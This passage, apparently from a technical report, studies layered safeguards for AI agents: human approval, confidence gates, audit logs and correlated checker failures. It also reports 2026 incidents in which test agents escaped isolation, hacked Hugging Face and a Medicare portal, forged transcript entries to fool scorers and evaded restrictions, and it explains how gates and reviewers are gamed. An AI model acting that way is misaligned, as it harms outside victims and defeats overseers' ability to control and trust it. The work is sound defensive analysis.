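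The experiment had no group that reviewed the same code without believing an AI had written it, or without seeing the checks pass, so it can't show how many misses came from deference and how many from faults that were hard to find. Difficulty did matter, since the success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Dissanayake and colleagues have some evidence on how quickly attention fades after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups contained only 12 and 6 people, however, and participants overall fixed about the same share of silent faults after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data comes from a much larger sample and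 is also consistent with fading attention. So are the interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners describe becoming less involved as their confidence in an agent grows.

Rarity is another likely cause, because a reviewer who almost never sees a dangerous request has little reason to expect one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which half of the requests broke the user's rules. Reviewers with a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of the rule-breaking requests. Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous request per session, refused 14% of these requests. The people, tasks and prompts also differed, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies only the share of bad requests, which would show how much rarity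 matters.

Inattention to rare dangers is also partly rational. The reviewers with the conventional prompt took a median of 16 seconds per request. At that speed, if one request in 2,000 is dangerous, a person spends about nine hours reviewing for each dangerous request and may still approve it.

Knowing about the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. Among the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after an adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference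 small enough to be chance. These are self-reports, and people who know about security may simply be more willing to admit their lapses.

Attackers can exploit these weaknesses in human confirmation. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether 303 people could be deceived through a compromised agent and found widespread susceptibility. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to verify. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. If the decline over a session in Anthropic's data reflects fatigue, an attacker who can make an agent send many harmless requests first can easily induce it.

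### Showing people a confidence score

A designer might show the reviewer the agent's confidence score to prompt closer checking when it is low. An attacker who raises the score could then mislead the reviewer as well as get past the threshold gate.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how people learn to use AI confidence scores. Each of 200 participants played 50 rounds. In each round, they saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence in that claim. They then judged whether the claim was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

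The participants were in four groups, which differed in how the score related to the truth:

| Confidence score | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for a score that was consistently too high or too low, but a reversed score was much harder to correct for. In the reversed-score group, 44% of participants had still not learned the pattern by the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

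Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for $v$, the chance a person gives the AI of being right, when the displayed confidence is $c$:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is sensitivity to its score, and feedback after each round changes both. At the start, the average values were about $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$. Someone with those values treats a displayed 90% as about 89%, so an untrained reviewer takes a high score almost at face value.

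It is harder to learn from experience when to distrust a gamed score than a reversed one. In the experiment's reversed group, every high score was a warning sign, and feedback was immediate. In the earlier example, where a 99% gate let through 100 crafted invoices, a clerk who learned perfectly from experience would still conclude that a high score is right 98% of the time. People also find out late about a diverted payment, and Li and Steyvers expect delayed or missing feedback to make learning harder.

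Other experiments are more favourable to displaying confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's confidence levels relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This is possible only if the confidence levels contain information about correctness, which an attacker removes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people and AI answering questions together, confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched answers. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question had more influence and increased appropriate switching by 12%. Such explanations help with ordinary questions, but when the AI is checking a forged invoice, the forger wrote the evidence they refer to.

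### What approval requests tell the reviewer

A person asked to approve an action also needs enough information to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 59 academic papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked for approval while the agent was working. Some, such as the default version of Manus, asked whether to allow an action but gave almost no context. Claude Code showed the raw command by default. The most informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a file or an outline of a plan, came with less common kinds of request.

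Like an action checker, a person who sees only the command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a set-up script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code inside the script.

Wang and colleagues found that every common way of reducing the number of confirmation requests has a drawback. An "always allow" button permanently widens what the agent may do, and only two of the 21 products offered a way to narrow it again. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced its requests by 84%, but this is safe only if somebody has set the sandbox's limits correctly. Approving a whole plan replaces dozens of decisions with one, but the agent may read an injected instruction after the user approves it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to judge actions while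 the agent runs, because nobody can list all of its possible action sequences in advance.

Wang and colleagues think the most promising approach is to ask for human confirmation only for risky actions. The research system RTBAS did this and prevented all targeted attacks in its controlled tests, with a 2% loss of usefulness. None of the 21 products had adopted it.

### Asking about consequences

Hossain and colleagues propose a different kind of request. Their example is a data leak that reviewing any single approval would not reveal. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and it then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains data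 the user said not to send.

Their interface puts the user's original restriction at the top of the request. Below it are the exact file and recipient, and a sentence explaining that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. A separate program, the monitor, supplies the facts by tracking which files the agent made from which others. If it can't determine what went into a file, it reports the gap. It never uses the agent's account of its actions.

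Hossain and colleagues tested the interface on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
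| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

From the first design to the last, approvals of bad requests fell by 31 percentage points and approvals of harmless ones by 6, so reviewers were both more cautious and better at telling the two apart. Most of the gain came from giving them more information. The effect of rearranging that information is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of bad approvals was 7.9 points lower with the last design than with the full log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The two designs did equally badly on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, with 7 bad approvals out of 30 each.

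A better request also takes longer to read. At the median times, 100 requests take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence display. The consequence display is therefore practical for a few important actions a day, but hardly for every command.

The study assumed that the sentence about the consequence was correct. In separate tests, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless cases. When it blocked actions with no person involved, the number of harmful actions that ran fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The monitor's detection rate for violations spread over several steps fell from 86% to 75% when attacks were adapted to it, and to 64% when some records were missing.

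Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias that the interface is meant to prevent, and they call for a test with deliberately wrong summaries. User studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) already give some reason for concern. A redesigned display of an agent's work made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The display's green tick marks beside supposedly satisfied requirements may have contributed.

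Directing a reviewer's attention to one thing can also make them miss others. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent on manipulative websites avoided some of the tricks, but focused on the agent's actions and overlooked tricks elsewhere on the page.

Hossain and colleagues also expect habituation to become the main danger once violations are rare. With the consequence display, their reviewers refused 14% of the harmless requests. If all 10,000 of an agent's actions needed approval and 5 were dangerous, reviewers who behaved the same way would stop about 4 dangerous actions and 1,400 harmless ones. Few people would keep refusing that often. Most would probably relax and miss a larger share of the dangerous actions.

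The monitor's results suggest keeping requests rare by letting software settle the clear cases and asking a person about the uncertain ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend this, with each request stating what evidence is missing. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer, which gives some support. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

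### What only people know

There is a case for keeping people involved even if they are bad at spotting dangerous commands. Wang and colleagues argue that only the user knows some of the information that determines whether an action is right. A clerk may know that the company is disputing an invoice, or that the owner agreed over lunch to pay a supplier early. A better model can't supply such facts if nobody has written them down. The clerk's employer can also authorise a payment, while a checker can only estimate whether the employer has done so.

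Wang and colleagues also point out that all 21 products kept people involved in security decisions and that none automatically checked actions against the user's intentions. This argument is now dated, because auto mode does something close to that check and became a default four months after their data ends. The argument from missing information still holds.

The data support human confirmation best for questions about what the user wants. Users reject 39% of plans. The developers studied by Wu, Wermke and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Wang and colleagues cite a test on vaguely described programming tasks in which letting agents ask questions raised their success rate by up to 74%. When Anthropic's checker missed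 a dangerous action, it had usually misjudged what the user had agreed to, which the user could have clarified.

There is much less support for using people as a second check on individual commands. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such reviews are more likely to work if they are infrequent and give the reviewer something specific to check. For example, a clerk who is asked "Approve payment to this supplier?" can check only the invoice, which may be forged. If the clerk is also told that the account number differs from the one on file, and asked whether anyone has phoned the supplier, they can check evidence that a forger doesn't control.

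## Audit logs: proofs, incident inquiries and legal duties

Suppose the company now requires human confirmation for payments, and a clerk approves the doctored invoice anyway. Weeks later, the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. Someone has to use the audit log to work out why the payment went through and which other payments the same account received.

### What to record

| What the log holds | Entry for the doctored invoice | What an investigator can do with it |
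|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | A copy of the invoice and the address that sent it | Find other invoices from the same sender |
| Proposed action | Pay €4,200 to the account ending in 4471 | Compare the proposal with what the bank did |
| Score and threshold | 99%, with the gate at 95% | Check how often 99% scores turn out right |
| Each checker's verdict | Amount within the limit; account not compared with supplier records | See which check should have stopped the payment |
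| Approver, and what they saw | Clerk 17, who saw the invoice but not the account on file | Judge whether the clerk could have noticed |
| Result | Bank confirmed the transfer, with the time | Ask the bank to recall the money |

The log also needs the versions of the model, the checker and the rules, because an investigator may otherwise test the wrong ones.

An audit log needs a separate entry for what the approver saw, because this can differ from the action taken. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the dangerous command appeared only on the screen, so a log of the commands that ran would have contained nothing unusual.

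Recorded scores can also reveal attempts to game the gate. Suppose six versions of one invoice arrive within an hour, with scores of 71%, 80%, 88%, 92%, 94% and 96%. No single entry looks odd, but the sequence suggests that someone is adjusting the invoice until it passes. The company should keep these scores away from outsiders, since exposed scores helped researchers copy Proofpoint's filter.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

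An intruder, or an employee who let a payment through improperly, might want to edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

Each entry in the chain stores a hash of its own content combined with the previous entry's hash. In a toy version, each entry holds one number $x_i$, and its hash $h_i$ is a remainder after division by 997:

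$$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 997, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 89 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Last digits of the account | 4,471 | 483 | 483 |
| 2. Confidence score (%) | 89 | 107 | 117 |
| 3. Amount paid (€) | 4,200 | 538 | 848 |

For the second entry, 31 × 483 + 89 is 15,062, which leaves a remainder of 107. For the third, 31 × 107 + 4,200 is 7,517, which leaves 538.

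The gate was set at 95%, so a score of 89% should have stopped the payment. An employee overrides the gate and later changes the logged score from 89 to 99. The hash stored with that entry, 107, no longer matches its content. If the employee replaces it with 117, the third entry's hash stops matching. If the employee corrects that one too, the chain is consistent again, but its final hash is now 848. An auditor who received the original final hash, 538, on the evening of the payment can see that somebody has changed the log.

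The toy function is far too weak for real use, because the employee could also change the amount to €3,890, which brings the last hash back to 538. SHA-256 has about $10^{77}$ possible hashes and no known shortcut of this kind.

The auditor's copy of the hash protects only the entries that existed when the auditor received it. A company that sends the auditor one hash a day leaves up to a day's entries open to undetected changes.

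Checking an early entry in a long chain means recomputing every later hash. A hash tree avoids this by hashing each entry, then hashing the results together in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of four entries, the proof that entry 3 belongs to the log consists of the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, hashes the result together with the hash of entry 4, hashes that together with the joint hash, and compares the outcome with the root they already hold.

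Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. Auditors should also compare roots with each other, because a dishonest company could keep two logs and show each auditor a different one.

These methods prove that a record hasn't changed since someone outside received the hash, but not that it was true when the system wrote it or that the system recorded everything. A 2026 inquiry encountered both problems.

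### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

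Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded from the recorded reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, which a list of network connections would not have revealed.

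OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could use this test whenever they have two records of the same events.

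The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that showed the agent issuing one command when a different one had run. In one case, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The examples METR found were small, obvious experiments aimed at fooling an automated scorer rather than people, but METR can't rule out subtler cases. The false entries were already wrong when the system recorded them, so a hash chain would have preserved them along with the true ones.

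The case for keeping logs outside the agent's control is stronger. Some agents realised they could edit or delete the logs inside their own working environment, but OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere, and METR found no successful edit after the fact. METR was less sure about the message board. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to a separate system on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed it since. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

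Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have AI agents do most of the reading. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. All the reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had skewed its analysis. If the same model acts and reviews the log, a flaw in it can affect both its actions and its review.

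More complete logs would not have answered every question. METR couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff traced the alert to agents using a message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

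OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made with hindsight, and it assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which they didn't do in June.

### The Medicare portal

The attack led OpenAI to review its older records, and it found another intrusion. During an internal evaluation, an agent researching public spending on medicine had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

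| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June, 4–5 am | |
| OpenAI's security team documents it | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 am | At least 29 days |
| Staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 pm | About 36 hours |
| Staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |

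Many reports date the access to 18 June, which is correct in universal time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days from then to the email of 10 September. The email was sent on 9 September in universal time, so the delay was 83 days. The difference is harmless here, but an investigator comparing two organisations' logs could mismatch events if the entries don't state a time zone.

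The review could find the access in August only because OpenAI had kept the records. The first delay arose because nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. The second had more to do with OpenAI's decisions. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned to inform people even with partial information.

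Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The records that revealed the breach belonged to OpenAI, whose agent had caused it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's investigation will also examine why the government's own systems didn't detect the breach. An outside victim can't make a company read its logs, which is one argument for a legal duty to report. Australia is considering such a duty, and OpenAI says it would welcome one.

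KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence about a third case, in which OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to an intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon said this was possible because OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that this access also took place in June and that OpenAI discovered it on 29 September. The 48 hours therefore run from the discovery, at least 91 days after the access. Real-time monitoring may well shorten future delays, but this case doesn't show that it does.

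### What agent logs hold, and what reviewers find in them

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes what its coding agent can log: user prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, tool results, use of external tool servers, and network connections allowed or blocked. Ordinary security software records that a file changed or a program started, and the Codex logs add what the user had asked for. When a security tool raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The list covers much of what the invoice company needs, though it doesn't mention what the approver saw on the screen.

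Vaughan (2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*) shows that an approval record can state the decision, the tool, and whether a person or a rule decided. He suggests that a company can use these records to prove that every command that ran either matched a rule or was approved by a person. The proof holds only if every way of running Codex produces records, and in April Vaughan (2026, *Codex CLI Observability*) noted that one produced none.

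Vaughan also recommends recording a random 10% of activity for routine monitoring, because full records are bulky. That is fine for measuring how much people use the agent, but sampling an audit log this way would be a serious mistake, because a single harmful session would have a 90% chance of being left out.

There is little evidence on how often log review finds harm. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a model that has reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents and flags problems within 30 minutes. The most common kinds of misbehaviour, including getting around restrictions and concealing uncertainty, each affected less than 1% of traffic. These are rates of misbehaviour rather than harm. Even a rate of 0.5% across 10 million runs would leave 50,000 to examine.

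The monitor found every incident that employees had reported, and others that they had missed. This is more reassuring if there were many reports. If there were only 20, the monitor could find them all and still have a miss rate of up to 14% on incidents of that kind, and the result would be little evidence about incidents that people rarely notice. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the coding agents' activity, but the Medicare access happened in an evaluation, where high coverage of coding work may not help.

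Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the search misses real breaches. Anthropic could estimate that rate by planting known cases among the transcripts, as it planted dangerous commands in its study of testers.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

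The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes logging compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, the same duty for the logs it controls. Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change this minimum period.

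Six months would have been enough for the Medicare case. But OpenAI is now reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, about eleven months before the October hearing, and a company that kept only the minimum would have lost almost half of those records. (The comparison is only about time. The Act doesn't generally cover the testing of models before their release.)

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The experiments on human confirmation suggest that telling reviewers about automation bias won't do much by itself, but authority and support could help if they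 include enough time to check.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who knows that the first has approved may simply agree. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are some of the most likely users.

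For these systems, Article 12 also sets a minimum for the log: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. This minimum doesn't include the match score or the threshold, so an investigator with a compliant log could still be unable to check whether anyone gamed the score. Article 12 doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident either.

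None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes remote biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the company in the example would probably have no duty under the Act to keep these logs.

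### Privacy, storage and logs that nobody reads

A complete log of the invoice agent contains bank details, employees' names and a record of how quickly each clerk works. Codex has a separate setting for logging users' prompts, so a company can leave them out, but an investigator may then be unable to tell what the user had authorised.

Deletion is awkward if the log has to remain unchanged. One solution is to keep each invoice in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. The company can then delete the invoice on schedule and still verify the chain. But a plain hash of an eight-digit bank account number isn't private, because a computer can hash all 100 million possible numbers within minutes and find the match. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, if the company deletes the random number together with the invoice.

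Storage is cheap for the invoice company. At one megabyte per invoice, 1,000 payments a month add one gigabyte. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, for unintended activity by its agents. It says the search costs more than $500,000 a day, and Information Age reports that it uses about 7,000 dedicated processors. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* says the review will probably take months. Assuming storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the data costs $1 million a month, compared with more than $15 million for searching it.

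People can't do this reading. OpenAI calculated that one person reading ordinary English text nonstop would need about 66 million years to get through that volume, Zakon.kz's *ИИ-агенты атаковали сайты* reports. AI models therefore do most of it, and they have the weaknesses METR found. A log also contains text that attackers wrote, so injected instructions could reach the model that reads it.

It helps to decide in advance which entries a person should check, such as payments to a new account. In the earlier example with 10,000 suppliers, a clerk would have five or six cases a week to check, counting both genuine and false letters.

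## Models and measurements of several layers together

Suppose the company now has an action checker and a clerk who approves payments, and each of them misses 10% of fraudulent invoices. If they fail independently, both miss the same invoice 10% of 10% of the time, which is 1%. For any number of independent layers with miss rates $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_k$,

$$P(\text{all miss}) = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k$$

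*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) multiplies the failure rates of independent safeguards to explain why very high safety usually takes several layers. Five independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises the general practice of recommending layers without quantifying how much each one contributes. It adds that the combined failure rate needs correcting when the layers are not independent.

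### Testing independence on published counts

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode and a person each judged the same dangerous commands, so the results can be used to test whether the two fail independently. Auto mode missed 116 commands (11.0%) and people missed 910 (86.4%). If the failures had been independent, both would have missed about 0.110 × 0.864 × 1,053 = 100 of the same commands, but they missed the same 110.

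| Who caught the command | Actual count | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 137 | 127 |
| Auto mode only | 800 | 810 |
| The person only | 6 | 16 |
| Neither | 110 | 100 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even 11% is below the 15% they caught among the rest, so some of the dependence between people's misses and auto mode's is probably real.

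Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that judge the same input:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 when the layers fail independently, and in Anthropic's data it is about 0.09, which is weak. The main problem with this pair is that people caught so few commands. Even if the layers had failed independently, people would have added only 16 catches to auto mode's 937.

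The experiment compared the two side by side and didn't run them in sequence. In a real sequence, a person who knows that a checker has already approved a command might look at it less carefully. It also matters who can overrule whom. If either one can stop a command, 110 dangerous commands run. If the person can overrule auto mode's blocks, and approves the same commands as in the experiment, then 800 more run, for a total of 910. That would be far worse than auto mode alone. (People would probably be more careful with a command that the software had just flagged, but Anthropic's counts don't show by how much.)

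### Why layers fail together

The dependence is much stronger when both layers are language models. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran a set of 174 fixed rules and several model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
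| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. For two layers with the same miss rate $m$, the formula is

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln m}$$

The two judges together were equivalent to $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$ independent layers, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and a judge together were equivalent to about two independent layers.

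Yang found no dependence between rules and judges in the data, but doesn't claim to have shown that they are independent. The rules had also been tuned on two of the three collections of actions. On the third, which covers cloud services and similar systems, they missed 53%. On a set of risky commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judges fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Such an attacker would look for actions that every layer misses, and an average correlation is little help in estimating how hard those are to find.

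Reliability engineers often describe this kind of dependence by the share of a layer's failures whose cause also defeats the other layers. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and half of those misses are forgeries good enough to fool any reader. These forgeries, 5% of all attacks, get past both layers. Of the other 95%, each layer independently misses about 5.3%, so both miss about 0.3%. In total, 5.3% of attacks get past both layers, compared with 1% if the layers were fully independent. A third layer of the same type lowers the total only to 5.0%, whereas the product formula gives 0.1%.

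The simplest reason for two layers to fail together is that they use the same model or similar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same architecture, or are more accurate. This suggests buying the checker from a different company than the agent, but the benefit may be small. Yang added a judge from another vendor, recording exactly which model answered each request, and found that the new judge's misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as theirs overlapped with each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote of five models gained less than half the reliability it would have gained if their errors had been independent.

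Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of judging model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. If that holds for action checkers, raising the threshold at which a second judge takes over won't help much, because the second judge would make nearly all the same confident errors.

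Some cases are hard for everyone, so this evidence doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the measure used. The company has the same fraud problem whether the misses come from difficulty or from a shared flaw.

Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same document, such as a forged invoice that both the checker and the clerk use. A clerk who sees the agent's 99% score also no longer gives an independent opinion. In the experiment with coloured dots, untrained people took a displayed 90% almost at face value, so a forger who games the score can influence both the gate and the clerk. The remedy for both problems is to give each layer some evidence that the others don't use.

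### Adding and removing one layer

The usual way to measure what a layer contributes is to switch it off and see how many more attacks succeed. The result is hard to interpret without knowing what then happened to the inputs that layer would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, looked at 19 layered defences against prompt injection. They found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts, but that what happened to those inputs was fully stated for only one.

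They show why this matters using a gateway their own group built. One of its stages, a small neural network, classifies borderline inputs. In a run of 25,000 prompts, switching this stage off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they defined "off". They then left the stage in place but replaced its verdict with a constant. This could change at most 152 decisions, all on attacks that a "harmless" verdict would have released. Replacing the stage with a much stronger classifier made almost no difference, because the gateway blocks most borderline inputs by default, whatever the stage's verdict.

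The invoice company could copy this test by sending planted fraudulent and genuine invoices through the whole system three times: once with the real action checker, once with a checker that always approves, and once with one that always blocks. If the system pays the same invoices in all three runs, the checker has no influence, however accurate it is by itself.

Yang also found that a layer's accuracy on its own didn't show how much it added to a stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but stacks with three judges caught nothing more, because the judges had already caught those cases. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught a few that three judges had let through.

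The measured benefit of a defence layer may not carry over to another system. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI operators in simulated control rooms. With GPT-5.4 mini as the operator, a full set of guardrails lowered attack success by 11 to 17 percentage points. Whether the guardrails helped at all depended on the operator model, probably because they recognised structured requests, while some models wrote more of their harmful turns as ordinary prose.

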